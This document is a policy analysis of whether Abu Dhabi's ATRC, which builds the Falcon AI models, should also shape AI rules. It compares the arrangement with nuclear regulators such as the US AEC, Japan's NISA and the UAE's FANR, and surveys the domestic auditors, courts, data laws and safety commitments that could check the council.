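ATRC has roughly the powers of the lobbyist in this scheme. It can influence the rules but does not control them, so the second premise is true of ATRC in a weak form. But the lobbyist normally argues for a goal that the decision-maker neglects, such as protecting wildlife. ATRC would often argue for the builder, whose interests a government with large AI ambitions is unlikely to neglect.

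### Bias without bad faith

The people who work at TII presumably want Falcon to be safe, so it isn't obvious why their advice or tests would be biased. Biber finds an explanation in principal-agent theory, which economists use to study what happens when one party (the principal) gives tasks to another (the agent) and cannot see everything the agent does.

How well an agent handles several tasks at once depends on whether the tasks help each other and how easily the principal can measure the results. Economists call tasks complements if work on one makes the other easier, and substitutes if it makes the other harder. An agency with several goals will tend to do too much of the work that is easy to measure, and too little of the work that is both hard to measure and an obstacle to its other goals.

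This can happen even if the agency wants exactly what its principal wants. The principal cannot be sure of that, so it rewards the results it can measure. The rewards then shift the agency's effort towards those results, whatever its staff believe.

Suppose TII's engineers had 100 working days left before a release. If they spent them improving the Arabic training text, the model might rise from third place to first on a public leaderboard, and the newspapers and the board would notice. They might instead prevent a leak by spending the time looking for leaked personal details, but they would get little credit for it.

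The Falcon-H1 report fits this pattern, with 30 benchmarks and none dedicated to safety. But this is weak evidence about the council's double role, because the theory applies to any developer and a laboratory with no policy role might have published the same list. The policy role makes the problem worse because an organisation that neglects a hard-to-measure goal can also advise the government on whether anyone should have to measure it.

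An agency could try to stop neglecting a goal by finding better ways to measure it. Al Bannai's call for common safety benchmarks is a step in that direction. Biber thinks agencies often fail at this on their own, because their history, sense of mission and staff's professional training all favour the old goal. His main example is the US Forest Service, which concentrated on timber and was slow to collect information about wildlife, even after Congress told it to manage the forests for several purposes.

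Perhaps the principal doesn't mind. Biber notes that parts of Congress kept asking for more timber, so the Forest Service was to some extent doing what it was told. Abu Dhabi's leaders might likewise accept some risk in exchange for faster AI development, in which case ATRC would not be distorting their policy. But hospital patients and bank customers would bear much of that risk, and they would still have good reason to want a second opinion.

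Some of the best data on the subject comes from Carrigan's book, which matched 1,062 US federal programmes to 144 agencies and compared the performance ratings the government gave the programmes between 2002 and 2008. Agencies that combined regulation with other work scored on average 32% lower than other regulators and 17% lower than agencies that did not regulate, according to the Cato Institute review.

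These figures have several limits as evidence here. The executive branch was rating its own programmes, and a low performance rating does not show biased judgement. Congress may also have given several jobs to one agency in the fields that were hardest to manage. Carrigan does not think conflicting goals alone caused the failure at the Minerals Management Service, and he puts much of the blame on political pressure. It seems fair to treat the third premise as a likely tendency that good management can reduce.

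### Whether openness corrects the bias

Hakim Hacid of TII has an answer to the fourth premise. He argues in *How the UAE Is Building a Different Model of AI Power*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, that transparency often strengthens safety because people around the world can test, criticise and improve an open model. If he is right, Falcon doesn't need one official examiner, because anyone with the weights can find the faults that TII missed.

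Open weights help outsiders scrutinize ATRC's models fairly well, but its influence on the rules much less well. An outside researcher can test whether Falcon gives dangerous medical advice, but cannot see what ATRC told the government about medical AI. Open weights also don't let the researcher delay a release or make a hospital stop using the model.

Al Bannai seems to accept part of the argument. He said in October 2026 that a model's builder should not be the only one to declare it safe, which concedes that builders are poor judges of their own work. He did not apply this to builders' policy advice, where they have the same interest. The argument against ATRC is weaker if some Emirati body has the power and information to correct the council.

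### The case for combining the roles

Supporters of the UAE's approach worry more about a government that cannot keep up with AI than about bias. Hacid calls the country's AI institutions a "whole-of-government approach". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East explains that this means treating research, regulation and deployment as "mutually reinforcing rather than sequential".

In a sequential system, a laboratory would build a model, a regulator would study it, and a hospital would try it only after that. By then a better model would probably be available. If the three work in parallel, they can learn from one another. A hospital might report that a model misunderstands older patients who speak in dialect, the researchers could fix the problem, and officials would know what to require of the next model.

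Hacid also thinks governance goes beyond oversight to include building "institutional bridges" between laboratories, government departments and companies, so that they trust each other and can share data. On this view, separating the people who build AI from those who make its rules does harm even when both groups are competent.

Builders also know things that are hard to learn from documents. Someone who has trained a language model knows how difficult it is to remove one patient's record from it, and is unlikely to write a rule that assumes developers can do so quickly. Such a rule would burden developers without protecting patients.

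A small state has another reason to keep its experts in one body. Every engineer who joins a separate regulator is one fewer for TII. A regulator with weak engineers would have to rely on what TII told it, so it might look independent but be unable to challenge TII's claims.

Biber gives this side some support. In his theory, complementary tasks are better done together, and he warns that splitting an agency is often impractical. He calls it "just plain silly" to have one agency for logging, another for mining and others for grazing and recreation on the same land. They would need another body to coordinate them, and it would face the same conflicts as a single agency.

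Much depends on which tasks are combined. Research into how language models leak personal data helps both to improve Falcon and to write a privacy rule, so the same people can sensibly work on both. But releasing Falcon on schedule conflicts with deciding whether it is safe enough to release, because a stricter decision makes the schedule harder to keep.

Hacid's phrase could also describe institutions that are more separate than it might suggest. Those in the article include the federal AI ministry, AIATC and TII, which have different jobs. A government can coordinate them closely and still give the power to judge models to one that does not build any.

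Regulators can therefore get most of the claimed benefits of integration by consulting companies. In many technical industries, they ask companies to comment on draft rules, hire their staff and visit their laboratories. This is slower than having everyone in one organisation, and the regulator may still misunderstand what it hears. But needing the builder's knowledge does not by itself justify giving the builder the final say over the rules.

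### The US Atomic Energy Commission

Nuclear power is a useful test of both sides of the argument because governments have tried both arrangements. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. Biber recounts that critics said this conflict of interest made it a poor safety regulator, and that Congress split it in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and research and development went to what later became the Department of Energy.

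The US Atomic Energy Commission had much of what supporters of integration want, including technical experts in the same organisation as the people who wrote the rules. Congress evidently decided that these advantages did not justify the conflict of interest.

This doesn't prove that the split made reactors safer. The accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, happened in 1979, five years after Congress created a regulator with no duty to promote the industry. One accident is not enough to judge the new system, but it shows that separation did not guarantee safety.

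The comparison with ATRC is also loose. ATRC has less power over the rules than the AEC had, because it cannot grant or refuse licences to AI developers as the AEC could to power companies. But it has a more direct stake in the product. It owns the institute that builds Falcon, while power companies owned most of the commercial reactors that the AEC licensed.

### Japan's regulator before Fukushima

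Japan's experience suggests that a separate office may not be enough. Its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was a distinct organisation, but it belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. The Cato Institute review goes further and describes NISA itself as responsible for both promoting and overseeing the industry.

Critics blamed this arrangement after the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, and in 2012 Japan moved nuclear regulation to a new authority outside the ministry.

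If TII set up its own safety team, or if ATRC gave the testing of Falcon to ASPIRE, the result would resemble NISA. The testers would have their own office and title, but they would not be independent, because they would answer to the same leadership as the builders. They might still be well worth having, since internal testers can find faults before anyone outside sees the model.

An earthquake and a tsunami started the Fukushima disaster, and it's hard to know how much a more independent regulator would have changed. People look for conflicts of interest after a disaster and seldom study agencies that had the same conflicts but no disaster. American politicians, for example, praised the Minerals Management Service until shortly before the Deepwater Horizon spill, then blamed its design and split it into three. Carrigan also warns that a reorganised agency will not necessarily do better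 than the old one.

### The separation rule in the Convention on Nuclear Safety

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps countries use nuclear technology safely and peacefully. According to IAEA (2024), the Convention on Nuclear Safety came out of expert meetings between 1992 and 1994, after Three Mile Island and the much worse accident at Chernobyl.

Article 8 of the *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety* (Centre for International Law, 1994) requires each state to have a regulator with enough authority, skill, money and staff to do its job. Under Article 7, that job includes licensing and inspecting plants and suspending or revoking licences. Article 8 also requires the state to take steps to ensure an "effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any organisation that promotes or uses nuclear energy.

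There is no exception for state-owned organisations, so the drafters evidently did not think that having no shareholders made a public builder fit to judge itself. They also covered promotion, so a body that only encouraged others to build reactors would have to be separate from the regulator too.

Even so, a similar rule for AI would let ATRC keep building Falcon, hosting summits and proposing research policy, because Article 8 protects the regulator from the builder's interests but does not stop the builder from giving advice. The UAE would, however, have to give another body the power to license and inspect developers, and enough staff to use that power.

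Such a rule would not relieve TII of responsibility either. Article 9 of the Convention leaves prime responsibility for a plant's safety with the licence holder, and the regulator checks the licence holder's work without taking it over.

The separation rule is weaker than its wording suggests. The preamble calls the treaty an "incentive Convention" based on general principles, and states are held to it mainly by reporting on their own compliance and reviewing each other's reports at least every three years. Japan was already a party while NISA was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, so "effective separation" can evidently cover a wide range of arrangements until something goes wrong.

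The IAEA itself both runs laboratories that use radiation and oversees them through an internal regulator. An outside review found the programme well established but advised the agency to consider formalising the regulator's continued independence, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time*. For a small operation with limited hazards, an internal regulator and regular outside review may be good enough. This gives some support to the view that a small state can manage without fully separating the building of AI from the shaping of its rules.

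### The UAE's own choice in 2009

The UAE had to choose between these arrangements before it built any reactors. In September 2009 a federal law created the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR). That December an Abu Dhabi law created the Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation (ENEC) to develop and run the country's nuclear plant.

Some of the people involved are now central to AI policy. ENEC's *President Establishes Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation* (2009) announced that Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, then Crown Prince and chairman of the Executive Council, had set up ENEC's board by decree, with Khaldoon Al Mubarak as chairman. Sheikh Mohamed is now the UAE President, and Al Mubarak is secretary general of AIATC. Both therefore have experience building something that a separate body must approve.

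The UAE government's *Federal Decretal Law No. (6) of 2009* (2009) separates the regulator from the builder in several ways:

- Only FANR may license nuclear activities, and nobody may carry them out without a licence. This applies to public bodies as well as private ones, so ENEC had to apply.
- The federal Cabinet appoints FANR's board, and members may not take part in any regulated activity, directly or indirectly.
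- FANR must publish its licences, its reasons for granting or refusing them, its penalties and summaries of its inspections. It may withhold information to protect security or trade secrets, among other reasons.
- FANR can inspect facilities at any time.

The two bodies also belong to different levels of government, which makes the separation clearer. ENEC is an Abu Dhabi company and FANR is federal, so the emirate that builds the reactors does not appoint their regulator. ATRC is also an emirate body, so the closest equivalent to FANR for AI would be a federal examiner.

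FANR's independence has limits, though. Article 13 of the law allows a board member to be replaced for misconduct, mismanagement or "any action that conflicts with the Authority's interests or objectives", and a hostile Cabinet could read that last ground broadly. *Independent regulator to monitor UAE nuclear power*, an article in The National reprinted by the Belfer Center, said the law would protect members from dismissal over unpopular decisions, but the wording gives them less protection than that.

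ENEC's *Nuclear Regulation* describes FANR as independent of ENEC and its operating subsidiary, which is probably the most accurate description. Sheikh Khalifa, as federal president and ruler of Abu Dhabi, created the two bodies within three months of each other. FANR could refuse ENEC, but it is much less clear that it could have resisted the leadership that wanted the reactors.

Some Emiratis doubted the new regulator from the start. Abdulkhaleq Abdulla, a political scientist at UAE University, welcomed the prospect of more transparency but said in the same article that the government's many existing rules on conflicts of interest had produced few results. He did not see how the regulator would be immune.

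The evidence since then is fairly encouraging. In 2011 an IAEA review team was impressed by how quickly the UAE had set up its regulator, FANR, and a later IAEA mission found that FANR had addressed 43 of the 48 findings from the 2011 review. The reviewers came from outside the country, so this is better evidence than the UAE's own descriptions.

FANR does not seem to have hurried its decisions to suit the builder either. Zawya (2009) reported that the first reactor was due to begin commercial operation in 2017, but FANR did not license its operation until February 2020, after more than 180 inspections. The delay may have had other causes, but it would be hard to argue that FANR approved the reactor without scrutiny.

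FANR is also a good test of the argument that a small state has too few experts for two organisations. The UAE dealt with this problem partly by bringing in international experts. According to a presentation hosted by ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, more than 200 staff and international experts spent over 150 person-years in 18 months on the 9,000-page application for the construction licence. That is equivalent to about 100 people working full time.

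That was expensive, and few small countries other than the UAE could have paid for it. Examining a model of Falcon's size would probably take a small fraction of the effort. AI experts are scarce and good ones are expensive, but that is more a reason to budget for a separate body than to go without one.

Abu Dhabi had tried separate regulation before FANR. In 1998, when it was considering partly privatising its power plants, it created a regulator for the power industry. It had more than 20 years of experience with this kind of arrangement when it founded ATRC in 2020.

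The motive for separating FANR from ENEC may not apply to AI. Justin Dargin, an expert on Gulf energy politics, told The National that the strict rules came largely from the UAE's need to convince other countries that its intentions were peaceful. The UAE wanted foreign reactors and fuel, and to be seen as different from Iran. Foreign governments have less reason to insist on an independent examiner for Falcon. The United States could have similar leverage because the UAE needs American chips, but only if it chose to use that leverage for this purpose.

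### Where the comparison with AI fails

FANR can send inspectors to the nuclear plant at Barakah and suspend its licence if they find a serious fault, but TII cannot recall a copy of Falcon once someone has downloaded it. An examiner would therefore have to act before the release, which makes an independent decision on release more valuable. The decision would have limited effect, though, because users in the UAE could download a similar model from another country.

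The possible harms are also very different. A nuclear accident can force whole towns to move and spread radiation across borders, which is one reason states wanted a treaty. Today's Falcon models are likely to cause much more ordinary harms. Having 100 people spend 18 months on a 7-billion-parameter model of the Emirati dialect would be far out of proportion to that risk.

The lack of agreed standards for AI gives supporters of integration a better reply. FANR could base its regulations on the IAEA's safety standards and older regulators' rules, but developers and governments agree much less on how to measure a language model's safety. Bill Borchardt, a senior official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, acknowledged in 2009 that countries with well-established nuclear programmes did not always have an independent regulator. Supporters could argue that AI is still at a similarly early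 stage, when builders and rule-makers need to work closely together.

Borchardt concluded, however, that history had shown the benefit of an organisation "solely focused on safety". The UAE also set up a separate regulator from the start, without repeating the American experience. AI testing is immature, which is a good reason for TII to help design the tests, but not for it to decide whether its own models pass.

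The comparison is also limited because, as Al Olama points out, AI is not one technology. The Convention covers only land-based civil nuclear power plants, which have a lot in common. A single AI regulator modelled on FANR might know too little about hospitals, banks and cars to regulate AI in all of them well, and a health authority might be better at judging a medical model. But a health authority would also be separate from TII, so this mainly affects which outside body should judge the models.

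The nuclear cases offer less guidance on defence. The Convention applies to civil plants and FANR's mandate covers peaceful uses, but EDGE has marketed military software that runs on Falcon. Governments rarely let civilian regulators inspect their weapons, so even a well-designed AI regulator might have no access to some of the uses where a wrong answer from Falcon could do the most damage.

For civilian uses, the differences affect how large an outside review should be and when it should happen more than whether one is needed. A rule on privacy tests for hospital models would probably be worse if TII's engineers didn't help design it. But ENEC presumably knew its plans better than FANR did, and it still had to submit 9,000 pages and wait for FANR to decide.

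## Who can check the council inside the UAE

ENEC could not run its first reactor until FANR, a federal body it did not control, gave it a licence. As far as the public record shows, TII needs no such licence to release a Falcon model. But ATRC still answers to other parts of the state, some of which have strong powers over it.

### Five tests for an overseer

Five questions help to decide how independently a body can check ATRC:

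1. Who appoints it?
2. Who pays it?
3. What information can it demand?
4. What can it stop?
5. What does it publish?

An overseer can do well on some of these and badly on others. An examiner with no ties to ATRC would be of little use if TII could refuse to hand over its test results. A powerful insider might do good work without publishing anything, but patients and customers would have to trust that it was good.

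Secrecy also makes the tests harder to apply. A check is probably absent if no law gives anyone the power to carry it out. But when a body has the power and publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it uses that power every month or never.

### What ATRC's founding law requires

Article 8 of Law No. 14, printed in the Abu Dhabi Government's gazette, requires ATRC to report to the Executive Council every three months and whenever the Executive Council asks. The reports cover ATRC's functions, achievements, budget, administrative and financial affairs, and progress. ATRC should have submitted about 26 quarterly reports by late 2026, but none appears to be public.

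The list includes achievements but not failures, accidents or risks. The Executive Council could presumably ask about those too, since it controls ATRC's budget and can change its functions. It may already have asked whether Falcon leaks personal data, for example. But ATRC writes the answer, and the Executive Council would need its own technical advice to know whether it was complete. Article 8 allows the Executive Council to name someone else to receive the reports, so it could send them to an outside AI expert without changing the law.

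A quarterly report may also come too late. If TII puts a model online in the first week of a quarter, people could download it for almost three months before the next regular report is due.

Under Article 10, ATRC receives a yearly government appropriation. This gives its best means of control to the Executive Council, which approves the budget and could refuse to pay for a model it thought unsafe. But ATRC also keeps the returns on its investments, and it may accept support for specific research from public bodies, companies, individuals and research funders. It spends that research support "outside the approved budget".

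If a defence company paid TII to adapt a Falcon model for its own use, the payment could bypass the annual budget that the Executive Council approves, though it should still appear in ATRC's quarterly reports on its finances. Grants and donations need the Executive Council's approval under a separate item, but the law does not define how a donation differs from support for a specific project.

Article 12 requires ATRC to have one or more external certified auditors, who verify its financial accounts and statements. ATRC's board appoints the auditors and sets their fees, so the auditors do badly on the tests of appointment and pay. They could confirm how much TII spent on safety testing, but not whether the testing was any good.

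### One chairman on both sides

In 2020 Mohamed bin Zayed, then Crown Prince, chaired the Executive Council and appointed his son Sheikh Khaled to chair ATRC's board. By 2024 Sheikh Khaled was Crown Prince, and ATRC listed him as chairman of both bodies.

He still chaired the Executive Council in April 2026, when two new members took their oaths, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *New members of Abu Dhabi Executive Council take oath before UAE President* (2026). The latest public report of him chairing ATRC's board seems to be Aletihad's *Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed chairs Advanced Technology Research Council board meeting* (February 2025). He probably still holds both posts.

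If he does, the quarterly reports would go from one body he chairs to another. He could approve ATRC's budget twice, once as chair of each. He would also appoint ATRC's board, so he could renew his own term.

He appears to take an active part in ATRC's decisions. At the first board meeting in 2020, he set seven priority fields for research and the board ratified them, Zawya reported. Four years later he approved plans for three VentureOne companies, in data security, autonomous vehicles and farming robots, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed chairs Advanced Technology Research Council board meeting* (2024). As chairman of the Executive Council, he would later oversee the results of his own decisions.

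This arrangement has some advantages. Someone who attends board meetings will learn more about a project than someone who reads about it four times a year. If Sheikh Khaled wanted to stop a Falcon release, ATRC would be very unlikely to refuse. The two members who joined the Executive Council in April run the departments of education and community development, which have no obvious stake in Falcon. They could also object, although criticising a project their chairman leads might take some courage.

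### The rest of ATRC's board

The fullest public list of ATRC's board dates from April 2024. It has seven names, and later evidence confirms only some of them:

| Member in 2024 | Other main posts | Latest evidence of a seat |
|---|---|---|
| Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed | Chairman of the Executive Council | February 2025 |
| Sultan Al Jaber | Head of the oil company ADNOC; chairman of the AI company Presight | June 2026 |
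| Khaldoon Al Mubarak | Head of Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund | April 2024 |
| Mohamed Hassan Alsuwaidi | Federal investment minister; head of the state holding company ADQ | October 2025 |
| Mansoor Al Mansoori | Chief operating officer of G42; chairman of Abu Dhabi's health department | April 2024 |
| Ahmed Al Kuttab | Chairman of the Department of Government Enablement | April 2024 |
| Faisal Al Bannai | Secretary general of ATRC | October 2026 |

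Abu Dhabi Government's *His Excellency Dr Sultan Ahmed Al Jaber* is the source for Al Jaber, including his role at Presight, and ADQ's *Leadership* is the source for Alsuwaidi. Al Bannai sits on the board because of the office he holds. The other members may have left. Board members serve renewable three-year terms, and if the board has kept to the cycle that began in May 2020, the latest terms ended in May 2026.

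These are experienced people who should be able to question a budget. The head of a large investment fund probably sees many weak business plans, and a G42 executive would know enough about AI to challenge an exaggerated claim. But most led organisations that stood to gain from faster AI development or that were likely to buy AI products. Judging by the posts listed, none was an independent researcher, a patients' representative or a specialist in AI safety.

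Al Mansoori's two outside posts matter most for oversight. In 2024 he chaired Abu Dhabi's health department and helped to run another AI developer while sitting on the board of Falcon's owner. A health authority is an obvious outside judge of medical models. His staff could still have judged Falcon fairly, but they would have been assessing a product from an organisation their chairman helped to lead.

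AIATC also reviews ATRC's projects, but it adds little independent oversight. The National's *President Sheikh Mohamed reconstitutes Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council* (2025) lists six of the seven people in the table, all except Al Mansoori, as members after the ruler re-formed AIATC in October 2025.

### Abu Dhabi's public auditor

The Abu Dhabi Accountability Authority audits the emirate's public bodies and is probably the strongest check on ATRC that does not report to the Executive Council. It reports to the ruler, who appoints its chairman and approves its budget, and ATRC has no formal say in either decision.

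Law No. 16 of 2023, also published in the Abu Dhabi Government's gazette, gives the auditor authority over government "councils" and over companies in which the government directly or indirectly holds more than 25%. This clearly includes ATRC, and it should also include VentureOne, AI71 and any start-up in which ATRC keeps more than 25%. The ruler can add companies below that threshold.

The auditor's powers to obtain information are extensive. Its staff can:

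- visit without warning and enter the headquarters without prior authorisation
- see and copy any document or electronic record
- log in to computer systems to check how well they protect data
- question employees, though they need the ruler's approval to call in the most senior officials
- hire outside experts.

Anyone who withholds documents from them can face up to a year in prison.

The auditor mainly examines public money, but its remit is wider than that of ATRC's external auditors. It reviews the "performance and risks" of public bodies and checks whether they follow the rules. It could naturally ask whether TII has a procedure for releasing models, who signs off on each one and whether staff follow the procedure. National audit offices in other countries do similar work on large computer projects. It would be a stretch to use the auditor's powers to decide whether Falcon gives safe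 medical advice.

Article 31 requires every audited body to separate its "supervisory, executive and controlling roles". This clause is probably meant for payments and contracts, so that the person who orders goods does not also approve the bill. The same principle would suit model releases, and the auditor could recommend that the people who build a Falcon model not also approve its release.

If the auditors discovered that TII had released a model after its own engineers reported a privacy fault, they could copy the engineers' reports and recommend a better procedure. ATRC would normally have 30 days to respond. If it rejected the findings, the ruler would decide. He is also the President, and Al Bannai advises him on advanced technology. He would have a close working relationship with one of the parties, though he might not side with ATRC.

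The auditor can suspend an employee during an investigation, for up to six months at first. It has no express power to halt a product, so it could not order TII to hold back a model.

The Abu Dhabi Accountability Authority is weakest on publication. Its staff must keep what they learn confidential unless the chairman or a court permits disclosure, and a breach carries one to five years in prison, a fine of up to AED 2 million, or both. The 2023 law does not require it to publish its findings about any particular body. It has published general reports, such as the *Accountability Report 2016*, which covers its strategy, its results and the bodies it audits. No audit of ATRC's AI work appears to be public.

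#### The auditor's chairman

Humaid Abushibs has chaired the authority since March 2020, a few weeks before the ruler created ATRC. He has also run the federal audit body since December 2022, according to *HE Humaid Obaid Abushibs*, a profile published by IAACA, an international association of anti-corruption authorities. A federal audit of an ATRC project would therefore also come under him.

He is also a member of AIATC, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *In his capacity as Ruler of Abu Dhabi UAE President issues resolution*, and so is Al Bannai. The audit law generally bars the auditor's chairman from other public posts unless the ruler approves, and from boards and government committees except under special rules. The ruler himself appointed him to AIATC, so the appointment is presumably lawful. But it gives the man who audits ATRC a part in setting the AI strategy that ATRC helps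 to carry out. If he later found that the strategy had wasted money, he would partly be criticising his own work.

#### Protection for people who report problems

The audit law also protects whistle-blowers. An employee who reports a financial or administrative violation to the auditor does not break a confidentiality agreement, and the auditor must arrange protection from mistreatment at work. The law specifically covers conflicts of interest, so it could help a TII employee who reports a colleague for steering a contract to a company the colleague partly owns.

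An engineer worried about a dangerous model would have less protection, because releasing a poorly tested model is not obviously a financial or administrative violation unless TII broke its own rules. The same law lets the auditor investigate statements that harm the emirate's "financial reputation" and makes malicious reports a crime. Neither provision should apply to an honest engineer, but they might deter some from reporting.

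### The federal technology bodies

The nearest federal counterpart to FANR in AI is the new Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority. ATRC does not appoint the authority's chairman, Omar Al Olama, and there is no sign that ATRC funds the authority.

However, the authority lacks FANR's powers. Its compliance work covers federal bodies, and ATRC belongs to Abu Dhabi. It must also align federal and emirate digital projects, according to Dubai Media Office, but this seems to mean only coordination. The announcement doesn't give it the right to see Falcon's test results or delay a release.

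Even with those powers, the authority would not be purely a safety regulator, because it is also supposed to increase the digital economy's contribution to GDP, develop AI-powered data platforms and build up the country's AI research. That mandate makes it much closer to the old US Atomic Energy Commission than to FANR. It would have some of the same reasons as ATRC to want Emirati models to succeed.

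The authority's chairman already has a way to watch how federal bodies use AI. According to Khaleej Times, Al Olama said the federal "agent control tower" logs every action and "thought" of the government's AI agents. If a ministry built an agent on Falcon, the logs might reveal faults that TII had missed. But they would not cover TII's own work, an Abu Dhabi hospital or a private company that had downloaded the model.

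The telecoms regulator is less likely to oversee the council now that it has lost its digital government arm. *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, left open whether the regulator or the new authority would handle connected devices, so the regulator might still have some say over a TII drone or sensor that uses a mobile network. A language model running on a hospital's own computers would be well outside the regulator's usual work.

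Less is public about the UAE Cybersecurity Council, a federal body that works to protect the country's networks. It would be a natural body to test whether an attacker could trick a Falcon-based agent into leaking files. It may have done so privately, since security agencies rarely publish the weaknesses they find. But no public document seems to require TII to submit its models for such a test.

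### Personal data

The UAE's federal data protection law probably does not apply to ATRC, so it is unlikely to give outsiders a way to examine TII's training data, even though web text contains a great deal of information about real people. Article 2 of UAE Legislation's *Federal Decree by Law Concerning the Protection of Personal Data* (2021) excludes government data and "governmental entities" that control or process personal data.

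SMEX, a digital rights group, lists the government exemption among the law's most significant exceptions and argues that such exemptions weaken the law's protection. That seems right for ATRC. If TII trained a model on government departments' records, the exemption for government data might apply even if the exemption for government bodies did not.

ATRC's companies are in a different position because the law's definition of an "establishment" includes companies wholly owned by the federal or a local government. The law should therefore cover AI71 when it handles a customer's personal data. It is less clear whether the law covers TII, because that depends on whether a regulator would treat TII as part of the government or as a company.

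The law is reasonably demanding of the companies it covers. They normally need a person's consent to use their data, with exceptions for reasons such as the public interest, medical care and scientific studies. Another exception covers information that people have made public themselves. A developer could rely on it for a blog post that someone wrote about their own illness, but not for a leaked medical file that a stranger posted online. Companies must also report data breaches to the UAE Data Office, which can investigate and impose penalties.

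Nobody has been able to enforce the law. Morgan Lewis wrote in June 2026 that the Data Office had never become fully operational and that the regulations needed to apply the law had still not appeared, more than four years after it took effect. The law firm HSF Kramer likewise described the office as "yet to be established". The new AI and Data Authority has inherited the office's functions and may start to enforce the law. If it does, AI71's customers would gain a real check on how the company treats their data, though ATRC itself would still be exempt.

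The country's two financial free zones have their own data protection laws and already actively enforce them. Morgan Lewis notes that their commissioners issue decisions and impose sanctions. A company based in Abu Dhabi's financial free zone would have to follow that zone's rules, so where ATRC registers a start-up can greatly affect who checks it.

Hospital records fall mostly under health law, so their oversight falls to the health regulators. In Abu Dhabi, that means the department whose chairman was on ATRC's board in 2024.

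### The courts

Courts do better than most Emirati bodies on the tests of appointment and pay, because ATRC neither chooses nor pays judges. People can also sue ATRC in its own name.

But a court can act only when someone brings a case, usually after something has gone wrong. If a doctor followed bad advice from Falcon and injured a patient, the patient would probably sue the hospital. To win against TII as well, the patient would have to show that TII broke a duty it owed, and no general AI law sets out what tests a developer must run. A company with a contract would have an easier time because it could point to a promise that TII or AI71 broke.

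A judge can order the parties in a case to produce evidence, but cannot routinely inspect a laboratory or review each new model. No case against ATRC over a Falcon model appears to have been reported. This might mean the models have caused little serious harm, or customers settle their complaints privately.

### New AI laws and model testers

The UAE has no general AI law, but it has had an AI ethics guide since 2022 and guidelines for using AI in public services since 2023, according to HSF Kramer. Both are only guidance, so TII would not face a penalty under them for releasing an untested model.

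A health-sector law could partly change this. The federal Cabinet has approved one that would cover data governance, safety standards and patients' rights, according to a GovCon Exec article that was online by June 2026, but the final text does not seem to be public. If the law requires hospitals to use only models that have passed an independent test, TII could keep selling to them only if its models passed. Little would change for Falcon if the law only requires hospitals to use AI responsibly.

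There is also no sign that the UAE created a national AI safety institute or a public body to evaluate models in 2025 or 2026. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, by comparison, tests advanced models from private developers. The UAE probably has no such body, but this is not proven, because a small unit inside a ministry could be doing similar work without a public name. The centre that TII set up with the World Economic Forum in 2026 would not be an independent check, because TII develops models itself.

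### Checks that are missing and checks that may be private

The table applies the five tests to the main domestic bodies. "Unknown" means that no public source settles the point.

| Body | Who appoints it | Who pays it | What it can demand from ATRC | What it can stop | What it publishes about ATRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | The ruler | Emirate | Reports every three months or on request | Budget, plans and functions | Nothing found beyond appointments |
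| ATRC's external auditors | ATRC's board | ATRC | Financial records | Nothing directly | Nothing found |
| Abu Dhabi Accountability Authority | The ruler | Emirate | Almost any document or system | Can suspend staff, but not a release | Nothing found |
| AI and Data Authority | Federal government | Federal government, presumably | No known power | No known power | Nothing found |
| Telecoms regulator | Federal government | Unknown | Telecoms matters at most | Telecoms matters at most | Nothing found |
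| Cybersecurity Council | Federal government | Federal government, presumably | Unknown | Unknown | Nothing found |
| Courts | Not ATRC | Not ATRC | Evidence for a particular case | Can give orders once someone sues | No Falcon case found |

The "Nothing found" entries have different causes. The Executive Council and the public auditor have the power to check ATRC and may have used it without publishing anything. The Executive Council takes an interest in how ATRC is run, and it appointed the director general itself, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Executive Council issues resolution appointing Shahab Essa Abu Shahab as Director General*. Its members could have questioned Al Bannai closely about every Falcon release. The auditor could have examined TII's release procedure last year and reported only to the ruler.

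No published law requires TII to show a new Falcon model to anyone outside ATRC before release, and none gives an outside body the job of deciding whether the model is safe enough. The Executive Council could have filled this gap with a private instruction, but hospitals and other customers could not rely on it without knowing that it existed. A data protection law does exist, but it exempts ATRC and had no working regulator by mid-2026.

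Even modest disclosures could be very informative. If the Executive Council published the Falcon portion of one quarterly report, outsiders could see whether anyone had asked about the model's faults. The auditor could also confirm whether it had ever reviewed a release, even if it kept the findings secret.

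## What outsiders can check

People outside the government, such as staff at a foreign hospital deciding whether to use Falcon, have to rely on what TII publishes and what they can find out for themselves. If the public auditor has examined TII's release procedure in private, that doesn't help them. In 2024 TII promised to publish an account of how it decides that a model is too dangerous to release, which may be the most useful document outsiders could have.

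### The promise TII made in Seoul

The UK and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, as an AI summit opened in Seoul. Sixteen organisations signed, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Abu Dhabi's TII and G42. *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge* (Stickings, 2024) quoted TII's chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, who called the institute a "firm believer" in trusted and secure AI. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gained more signatories in February 2025, bringing the total to twenty.

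The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy in a database of AI policy documents. Signatories promised to:

- assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable", and explain how they chose them
- describe what they would do if a model reached a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy it if they could not bring the risk back down
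- explain how outsiders, such as academics and governments, take part in assessing the risks.

According to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), they were to set this out in a published safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. A developer might write, for example, that it would not release a model that helped an untrained person make a dangerous virus, and name the test it would use to check for this. An outsider could then ask for the test result.

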